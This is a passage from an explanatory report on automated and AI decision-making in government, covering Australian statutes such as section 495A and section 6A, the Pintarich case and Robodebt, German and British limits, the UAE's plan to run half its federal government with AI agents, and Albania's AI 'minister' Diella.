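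The social security provision, section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1999), is much shorter, at two sentences. It gives the power to the secretary, the public servant who heads the department. Correcting a mistake is also easier. Section 126 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) lets the secretary review an officer's decision without anyone asking, and change or replace it for any sufficient reason. Section 126 doesn't mention computers, but it presumably covers a program's decisions, because they count as the secretary's own.

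| Question | Visas (section 495A) | Social security (section 6A) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise a program? | The minister | The secretary |
| What may it do? | Make decisions, exercise powers and take related steps under listed provisions | Make any decision the secretary may make under social security law |
| Whose decision is it in law? | The minister's | The secretary's |
| Who may replace it? | The minister, if the program malfunctioned and the change helps the applicant | The secretary, for any sufficient reason |

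Both provisions leave formal authority with people. The minister or secretary can stop using the program at any time, and parliament can repeal either provision. But neither provision requires the department to keep staff who could make the decisions without the program.

### Forty-six statutes

The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper, counts 46 instances of statutes that authorise automated decisions, in areas such as biosecurity, aged care, veterans' entitlements and passports. Parliament added them one at a time over more than two decades, and their terms differ. Some cover only decisions, while others extend to every power under an act. Under the *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII, 1953), the minister can arrange for a computer program that the secretary controls.

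Most of the systems in use are simple and apply fixed rules, such as a formula in the legislation for calculating a payment. But the statutes generally refer to a "computer program", which on a plain reading includes a large language model. A minister might therefore not need a new vote in parliament to replace the rules engine with a language model, even though nobody voting in 2001 could have had such a system in mind.

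Parliament checks some extensions of automated decision-making. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that a parliamentary committee asked Clare O'Neil, then the home affairs minister, to assure it that a program would not completely automate discretionary decisions. The government's explanatory statement had given no reason why automation was necessary. The committee worried that a program would apply fixed criteria to people whose cases an official should judge individually.

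### Does a decision need a human mind?

A tax case shows what can happen when a computer produces an official letter and no statute makes the letter a decision. By November 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision?* (2018). He asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest. In December it sent him a letter accepting A$839,115.43, including estimated interest, if he paid by 30 January 2015. That would have saved him more than A$300,000.

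His bank lent him the money on the basis of the letter, and he paid on time. The following August the tax office told him that it had issued the letter in error and that the sum left out some of the interest (The Tax Institute, 2018). An officer had generated the letter from a bulk template. According to the tax office, quoted in Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the officer could not change the letter's wording or interest calculation, or even see the letter before it went out.

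In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), two of the three judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that, in their view, a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. They agreed that the letter, read naturally, accepted the lump sum in full settlement, but no official had reached that conclusion, so there was no decision. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that an attempt to take the case to the High Court failed.

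The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He argued that technology had changed how governments make decisions and that the legal idea of a decision had to change with it. Otherwise an agency could send a letter that looked like a decision in every respect and later disown it because a machine had written it.

Kerr seems right about the danger. The majority's rule formally protects the requirement for human judgement, but it disadvantaged a man who could not have known what an official had or hadn't thought. A provision like section 495A would have helped him if it had covered the letter, because the tax office would then have been bound by its computer's output. Such provisions remove the requirement for human thought, but they also stop governments from choosing afterwards which of their automated letters are binding.

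### Robodebt

Australia's best-known failure of automated government is Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded repayment of benefits from people who often owed nothing. The scheme was unlawful, and it used arithmetic and data-matching rather than AI.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the earnings recipients had reported to it with those employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data usually gave a total for a whole year or a long period of work. When the reported earnings didn't match, the department divided the tax office total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each one.

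Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. Someone earning between A$100 and A$1,100 therefore receives

500 − 0.5 × (earnings − 100).

A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$500 each fortnight, or A$6,500 in total. Then she finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the year she has earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. At that income, the formula gives A$50 a fortnight, so the program calculates that she should have received A$650 while she was out of work. It sends her a demand for the other A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

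Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Few people on unemployment or student benefits do, because most of those who work have casual jobs or spend time between jobs.

Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually checked the results, often by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, which sometimes meant finding payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove what they had earned, the department used the averaged figure. The department had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but in late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

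Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

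Section 6A did not make the scheme lawful. It lets a program make only those decisions that the secretary could make, and the secretary could not lawfully demand money from someone without evidence of an overpayment. A yearly average is not evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight. Under the visa law's definition, the program would have counted as malfunctioning from its first day, even though it did exactly what its designers wanted.

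### Nearly five years of warnings

Government lawyers knew about the problem before the scheme started.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advise that averaging is inconsistent with the legislation | The proposal goes to cabinet without the warning, and the scheme begins in July 2015 |
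| From March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, finds in several cases that averaging cannot prove a debt | The government doesn't appeal, and averaging continues |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice finds no proper legal basis for the method | The department never obtains a final version |
| September 2019 | The solicitor-general, the government's senior legal adviser, says the debts are unlawful | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November |

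Carney's rulings might have ended the scheme in 2017, but tribunals at that level did not publish their decisions or set binding precedents. A person who won had their own debt cancelled, but the program continued for everyone else. If the government had appealed, it would have risked a public ruling on the method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the department's treatment of people in a 2017 report on the scheme but did not call averaging unlawful.

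Court challenges were eventually more effective. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could rule. But in Deanna Amato's case, the government agreed in November 2019 to court orders declaring her debt invalid. In May 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million to 373,000 people, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement that added A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more.

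The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt was not a loss of control over a machine, because ministers could have stopped the program on any day in those four years. Once they decided to, they did it within weeks. They had reasons to wait, since the government was counting on the money in its budget. The scheme also doesn't count as a lawful step, since the government had legal advice against the method before it began.

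The scheme shows how slowly the law can catch up with an automated programme. Almost five years passed between the first written warning and the Amato orders. The hypothetical agency, by comparison, lost its last caseworkers within three years of its statute.

### The rules in late 2026

The royal commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit these systems. The government committed to considering both ideas.

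The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on automated decision-making from November 2024 to January 2025 and summarised the responses in August 2025, in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025). On 20 July 2026 the government announced that the attorney-general would lead work on a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making, one of five AI safety priorities according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) quotes the framework's aim as "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions. The consultation paper said the existing provisions that let computers make decisions would keep operating in the meantime, and they still do.

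Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. She complains on her web page, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026), that the framework the commission recommended still doesn't exist. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would require risk assessments and forbid automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Bills from independents rarely pass in Australia.

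Until there is a framework, departments that want a new provision have drafting guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, the government's legislative lawyers. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) says that a system needs express authority in legislation to make a decision under that legislation. Departments must consult the Attorney-General's Department, include safeguards and name, by title, a "natural person" who has ultimate responsibility. But in some cases the guidance allows them to name the agency itself.

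From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will also have to include key details about automated decisions, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) explains. In May 2026, the privacy regulator, the OAIC, was still asking for views on how this should work, through its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026).

Naming a responsible person is useful because it gives courts and voters someone to blame, but it doesn't mean that person controls the decisions. A minister who spent one minute on each of a million decisions would need more than eight years of full-time work. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has all the formal authority but knows almost nothing about the individual decisions.

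### German and British limits

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority no discretion or room for judgement. Under this rule, a program could calculate a fixed fee but could not decide whether someone is fit to hold a licence. Social benefits are a large exception. They come under a separate procedural code, which permits full automation whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

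Britain, by contrast, has loosened its limits on automated decisions. Its social security law has allowed computers to make decisions since 1998, but data protection law gave people a general right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that right with a general permission to automate such decisions, provided the organisation tells the people affected, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which would include decisions on many disability claims.

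The German rule applies before anyone suffers a bad decision, while much of the British protection depends on people complaining afterwards. Robodebt is a strong argument for the German approach. The Attorney-General's Department concedes that unlawful action can cause considerable harm before reviews and court cases stop it. But the German approach depends on legislators being able to say in advance which decisions require judgement. Deciding whether someone lives with a partner, for example, can require judgement when two people share a house and sometimes a bed, even though it sounds like a plain question of fact.

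### The case for letting a computer decide

Speed is the obvious benefit. A program can decide a simple application almost at once, which matters to a person waiting for a first benefit payment. It can also handle a sudden rise in claims when an agency could not train new staff quickly enough.

One argument for letting computers decide is that they can apply complicated law more consistently than people do. The Attorney-General's Department still relies on a 2004 report by Australia's Administrative Review Council that attributed officials' errors to ambiguous and frequently amended legislation, high staff turnover, pressure of work and limited training. A well-designed program applies the latest version of the rules to everyone and gives people in the same position the same answer.

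Consistency also changes the pattern of mistakes. If caseworkers each get 5% of decisions wrong, independently of one another, they will make about 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, almost certainly between 4,800 and 5,200. If a program has a 5% chance of containing an error that makes every decision wrong, the expected number of mistakes is also 5,000, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation.

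A mistake that a program repeats in every case should be easier to find and correct, provided outsiders can see the rule. One change to the program then fixes every later case. Robodebt's rule was simple enough for a schoolchild to check, and lawyers and journalists understood it once people started showing them the letters they had received. An error inside a machine-learning system might harm just as many people without anyone being able to say what the error is.

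The best argument for these statutes is that they are public. Anyone can read section 495A and find out who may authorise a program, for which decisions, and who is responsible for the result. A member of parliament who dislikes it can propose its repeal. In year three at the hypothetical benefits agency, by contrast, a manager changed a default setting and no legislator heard about it. If all transfers of authority to computers needed a statute, it would be much harder for humans to lose control without noticing.

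Repeal would still achieve little if nobody could take over the work. The same consultation paper warns that automation can erode decision-makers' skills and make them more likely to rely on the system. No Australian provision described above requires an agency to keep a trained team, or to test whether such a team could still decide cases without the system. Adding such a requirement would be a modest change to a two-sentence law.

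The Australian guidance also has a large exception. Express authority is necessary when a system makes the decision, but it may not be when the system only recommends one. In an example from the Attorney-General's Department, a computer recommends a decision and an official signs it after little or no analysis of their own. Legally, the official has made the decision. The department suggests that such systems may deserve the same safeguards as full automation because they influence the result. Until those safeguards apply, an agency can avoid a debate in parliament by keeping one person to sign. Experiments on human review can test whether that person would catch a mistake.

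## The United Arab Emirates: buying AI agents for half of government

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. For example, it might check a licence application, ask for a missing document and issue the licence. The Emirates have proceeded mainly through cabinet decisions, contracts with technology companies and targets for officials, whereas Australia's parliament passed statutes that let computers make decisions.

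### An order with a deadline

The president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, gave the order. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, promising "autonomous execution and decision-making" and saying that AI could already carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". The president's brother, Sheikh Mansour, oversees the programme, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, runs it. During the two years, the government will assess ministers and agency heads on how well and how quickly they adopt AI.

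A week later the finance minister told the Federal Tax Authority, whose board he chairs, to start preparing, according to maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026). In May the cabinet told every ministry and federal body to form a team under its own minister or chief, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The teams also choose the indicators used to judge the transition, so the people under pressure to move fast help decide what counts as success.

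The plan covers the government's internal operations as well as services to the public. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) lists human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit among the operations that will move to AI agents. An agency that automated both procurement and internal audit would use agents to help choose its suppliers and to check how the money was spent.

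The plans also cover policy work. In September the cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* says that the advisers analyse the policies and legislation that come before the cabinet, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and recommend what to do. They will also track whether ministries carry out decisions. At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system for issuing its own decisions with support from AI agents.

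On 25 November the cabinet approved a government-wide strategy for AI agents and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run them. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's main targets: federal bodies should at least halve the time they need for operations and for developing strategies, run at least 90% of their AI agents on secure government infrastructure, and improve the quality and accuracy of their work by 90%. The last target presumably means removing most errors, since an office that already gets 95% of its decisions right can't become 90% more accurate. Officials would first have to find out how many errors they make now.

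Two days later the government announced FedAI's first 17 partners. The full list was still unpublished on 29 November, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026), but Arabic.AI had confirmed that it was a partner. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) also names Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud.

### What is running

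Most of this is still a plan. The first phase consisted of training staff, surveying services and setting priorities, and in September ministers were still reviewing projects for the next phase, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026).

| Area | Target or plan | Launched or in use |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Half to use AI agents by about April 2028 | Generative AI in the finance ministry's call centre |
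| Internal operations | Half to use AI agents by the same date | Four agents launched in May 2026, and about 140 assistants at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs |
| Policy and cabinet work | Complex decisions ten times faster | Cabinet AI Advisor, approved for launch in September 2026 |
| Staff | More than 80,000 employees trained | Programme launched in May 2026, with nine companies joining in November |

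The four agents launched in May deal with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* mostly describes them as helping people, despite the talk of autonomy. The procurement agent supports procurement teams, for example, and the customer service agent finds information for staff who answer the public.

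The UAE has published fewer results than targets. The finance ministry reports in *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026) that its call centre, which uses generative AI, resolved 97.11% of queries at first contact in the first half of 2026 and answered calls in eight seconds on average. Those are good figures for a call centre, but they measure speed and convenience, not accuracy, since a caller can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

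The government could therefore cancel most of the programme fairly easily today, because most of the people who did the work before are still there. That may change after March 2027, when the government plans to launch Mira, an AI assistant through which people will request federal services in ordinary language. Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026) reports that the prime minister has ordered all federal bodies to connect their services to it. The headline of Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) calls Mira the "unified and exclusive" platform. If ministries close their older websites and counters, a fault in Mira could cut people off from all federal services at once, and the government would find it much harder to switch Mira off.

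### How a purchase moves authority

Suppose a licensing office buys an agent to process applications. The supplier has to set some defaults, such as how confident the agent must be before it approves an application without asking anyone. The office can change that threshold, but the supplier's engineers know far more about its effects, and an official who changes it will be blamed if something goes wrong. The office will therefore probably keep the default, which means the supplier will have decided how many applications a person sees.

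The office then reorganises around the agent. It rewrites its forms so that the agent can read them, merges two teams and drops a step that only made sense for human staff. The UAE programme explicitly aims to redesign policies, processes and procedures around what AI can do. A redesign may bring most of the savings, because putting an agent into an unchanged paper process often just moves the delay to another step, but it also leaves the office with no old procedure to go back to.

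Next, the staff lose practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may explain part of the fall, and spotting growths is a different skill from judging an application. Still, these doctors were experienced specialists, and the decline appeared within months.

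By this point leaving has become expensive. If it would cost the office S to leave, and a rival would be better by g a year over a contract of T years, the office should switch only if

g × T > S.

The current supplier can therefore be worse than its rival by up to S/T a year and still keep the contract. If leaving would cost 60 million dirhams and contracts last five years, that is 12 million dirhams a year. If the office lets its experienced staff go and the cost of leaving doubles, the supplier's advantage doubles too. The supplier can use this advantage to raise prices, or to refuse the office's requests to change the agent or explain its decisions.

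None of these steps requires a legislative vote, and later officials will keep renewing the contract because that is cheaper than the alternative.

### How hard governments find it to leave

Britain's state-owned Post Office is an example of lock-in. In 1999 it began equipping its branches with an accounting system called Horizon, now run by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and British courts relied on its figures to convict more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could have caused such shortfalls. The Post Office had already tried and failed to replace it with an IBM system, and a later replacement ran late. At the end of 2025, branches still used Horizon and the Post Office still paid Fujitsu to support it.

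Britain's tax authority had a related problem after it handed its computing staff and systems to an outside company in 1994. In *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), the National Audit Office raised concerns about whether the authority had the skills to manage without its suppliers. The authority ended the contract in 2017 but kept some of the same companies for part of the work.

Lock-in also affects the infrastructure that AI agents run on. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud providers in a year, and that fees for moving data and technical differences between providers discourage switching. The low switching rate is weak evidence of lock-in by itself, because satisfied customers don't switch either.

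Some governments do switch software suppliers. In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source alternatives. Switching AI agents may be harder, because e-mail follows standards that every provider supports, whereas an agent's instructions, permissions and records of past cases may work only on the platform where the agency set them up.

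FedAI could help with this. If many companies offer models on infrastructure the government controls, a ministry can threaten to replace one with another, which no branch of the Post Office could do. Ministries that share tools also don't have to negotiate alone. But FedAI protects the government mainly from dependence on a particular company, and a ministry that can choose among 17 suppliers of AI agents may still be unable to manage without the agents.

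The training programme raises a similar doubt. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists the companies that will help train the staff: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. They know the technology well, but several of them sell it, and they have little reason to teach officials to work without it. An employee could become expert at directing agents while forgetting how to decide a case alone.

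### "Human leads, AI enables"

This phrase is the programme's official assurance about control. Aletihad's *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI conversion workshop* (2026) calls it the core principle of a workshop on strategy and policy work. The phrase is compatible with the promise of autonomous decisions if people set the aims and agents decide individual cases. But people can lead in a useful sense only if someone notices when an agent is wrong.

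Psychologists have studied for decades how well people do this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid.

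By 2022 many governments required a person to oversee their algorithms. Ben Green examined 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they do harm. He found that people generally cannot do the checking required of them, and argued that the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier to adopt a bad system and then blame the reviewer for its mistakes. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

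Experiments since then mostly support the first part of the argument. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones classified 20% correctly and the very experienced ones 45%.

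Training in AI may not solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from a language model, which they could ignore. Doctors given sound advice scored 85% on average, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%. The sample is small, but these doctors had the kind of training that the Emirates plan to give their officials.

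People's attitudes to AI also seem to affect how well they check its work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Their opinion of AI was the best predictor of how well they did, and sceptics caught more of its errors than enthusiasts. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. The manager at the benefits agency created the same incentive by asking caseworkers to justify every disagreement in writing.

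These findings are directly relevant to the Emirates, where the government links AI training to promotion and assesses ministers on how quickly they adopt AI. An official who keeps overruling an agent slows the office down and may seem not to have mastered the technology. The incentives clearly favour enthusiasts, but nobody has tested federal employees there, so applying the findings to them is a prediction.

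*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than identical advice from a human expert. People may be poor at checking confident advice from any source. If so, a minister who signs whatever her officials draft would be no better protected than one who signs whatever an agent drafts, although she can at least question her officials.

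### Where review worked

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the system showed some wrong scores because of a technical fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were more likely to depart from the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had evidence independent of the score.

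The largest success comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual method. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and did 44% fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed, and found no more of them with AI than without.

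The radiologists still read the mammograms themselves and used the AI to decide where to spend their time. Researchers could check the results because a missed cancer eventually shows up, whereas a wrongly refused permit goes unnoticed unless the applicant complains. Independent evidence was one condition that made review work in Sweden and Pennsylvania, and it is the one an agency can copy most easily, by letting reviewers see the original file before the AI agent's recommendation.

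### Twenty-nine seconds

Even a good reviewer needs time. Suppose an agency makes 2 million decisions a year and employs 100 reviewers, who each work 1,600 hours. The time for each decision is

(100 × 1,600 × 60) ÷ 2,000,000 = 4.8 minutes.

Someone can read a short file and form a view in 4.8 minutes. If agents let the agency make ten times as many decisions and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have 29 seconds for each decision, barely enough to open the file. A tenfold increase is plausible, since Al Gergawi wants the government's 80,000 employees to have the productive capacity of 800,000, according to Aletihad. But that target covers all kinds of work and doesn't set how many employees will check decisions.

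The agency could hire 900 more reviewers, but that would use up some of the savings that justified the purchase. It could instead review a random tenth of the decisions, spending 4.8 minutes on each. Suppose a fault makes one decision in 1,000 wrong, or 20,000 of the 20 million. The sample will include about 2,000 of these. If the reviewers recognise only one in five, roughly the rate at which the inexperienced radiologists resisted bad advice, they will still find 400, which should be enough to show that something is wrong. Most of the other 19,600 people will have to live with the wrong decision until someone traces the fault and reopens their cases.

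Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to keep control of a system, though it does little to protect each individual. It also fails if reviewers cannot see the error in the file, for example because the agent left out a key document.

### What one ruler can order

The rulers of the UAE's seven emirates choose the president, and the Federal National Council, which has some elected members, mainly advises. The cabinet could therefore approve a plan to automate half of government without winning over an opposition, and voters cannot remove the people responsible if the plan goes badly.

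Its leaders can also reverse course quickly. In December 2021 the government announced that the federal working week would run from Monday to Friday instead of Sunday to Thursday, and offices changed over less than four weeks later. An order to stop using AI agents would reach every ministry just as fast. But staff would then have to remember how to do the work manually, a difficulty that changing the working week did not involve.

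A ruler also has to learn that something is wrong. In Australia, it took outsiders and the courts to end Robodebt. The Emirates have courts and complaint lines, but the law there punishes much public criticism of the state. The officials best placed to report a failure answer to ministers whose own assessments depend on adoption. The country's leaders have repeatedly presented the programme as a world first, which makes bad news less welcome. They may hear about a problem only after it has become expensive to fix.

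In the near term, the programme will probably move effective authority from ministries to the centre. The Cabinet AI Advisor comments on the proposals that ministries bring to the cabinet, then tracks how ministries act on the cabinet's decisions. Agents also don't refuse orders on principle, which human officials sometimes do. Both concentrate power in a small group at the top, who will keep control only as long as they can judge proposals without the Advisor.

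## Albania: an AI system named as a minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. He said it would take over public procurement, in which the state chooses companies to supply it with goods and services. In October 2026 the Constitutional Court found that Diella is not a minister and that using AI cannot transfer public powers, but it rejected the opposition's request to annul the provisions behind the appointment.

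### From help desk to cabinet

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. According to McCarthy Tétrault (2025), a Canadian law firm, it helped people navigate the site and obtain official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft.

Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU has repeatedly raised corruption as a problem. Rama presented Diella as the solution. The Express Tribune's *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reports that Diella would manage and award every tender in which the government hires a private company. Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

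The legal documents, however, gave Diella no powers and made Rama responsible for the software. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj issued decree 331, which appointed Rama as prime minister. Under its second article, in AI World's translation, he "also exercises the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Decree 333, issued three days later to appoint the cabinet, has a similar provision, and Diella is not among the 16 members it lists.

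Rama relied on this arrangement when the new parliament met on 18 September. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that he gave Diella part of his speaking time because the decree had made it his responsibility. A video then showed an avatar in traditional dress saying it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition deputies shouted, banged on their desks and walked out.

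A month later, DW found that Diella was still giving simple answers on e-Albania, and it found no evidence that Diella made decisions. The government had not explained what data Diella used or who supervised it. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thought it was mainly a distraction, because the opposition had come to parliament to dispute the election but argued about the avatar instead.

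By November 2026 the Constitutional Court was describing Diella as an instrument for processing data in procurement and tendering, a more serious job than answering questions on a website. But the description could apply to a program that files bids or to one that ranks them for an official to sign, and the second would have far more influence.

### Honest software in a fixed tender

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, have investigated tenders run by AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella. In December 2025 they took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, who were placed under house arrest. Tirana Times (2025) reports that SPAK suspected both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated public procurement. According to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*, prosecutors were examining 12 tenders,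 mainly for maintaining government servers, whose winners they believed had been chosen in advance.

These are allegations, and they don't concern Diella itself. According to BalkanWeb, Rama has called AKSHI a success story and said the arrest of its director was rushed. The High Court later replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reports that she was still under investigation in October 2026. AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority, so Rama is politically responsible for both Diella and the agency that works on it.

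The investigation also raises doubts about what an incorruptible program could achieve. People can fix a tender before any bids arrive, by choosing criteria that suit one company. Suppose a ministry gives each bid a score of

w × (price score) + (1 − w) × (experience score),

where w is the weight it puts on price. Firm A is cheap but new, and scores 100 for price and 50 for experience. Firm B scores 70 and 100. Firm A wins if

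100w + 50(1 − w) > 70w + 100(1 − w), or w > 0.625.

An official who wants B to win can set w at 0.6. The program then correctly calculates 82 points for B and 80 for A. The official has chosen the winner without tampering with the software or its output.

A program could still make corruption harder. It can't take a bribe, it can record every change to the criteria, and it could keep bids sealed until the ministry has published the weights. These are improvements over a committee that scores bids in private, but they depend on someone outside the ministry and AKSHI being able to inspect the program. Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that putting Diella in charge of procurement could allow corruption on a new scale.

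### The case in the Constitutional Court

Thirty-nine deputies from the opposition Democratic Party asked the court to annul the two provisions on Diella. Such a case needs the support of at least 28 deputies, a fifth of parliament's 140 members. According to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), they argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law. They also argued that the president had upset the separation of powers and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers.

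The judges considered the case on the written documents on 26 May 2026 and decided it on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints their announcement. In it, the judges first note that the court had never ruled on AI before. They then state a general principle that the use of AI cannot change who exercises public powers or who answers for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers.

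The court did not decide whether the decrees respected that principle. It considered whether it could review them under Article 131 of the constitution, which lists the cases it can hear, and rejected three possible grounds for doing so.

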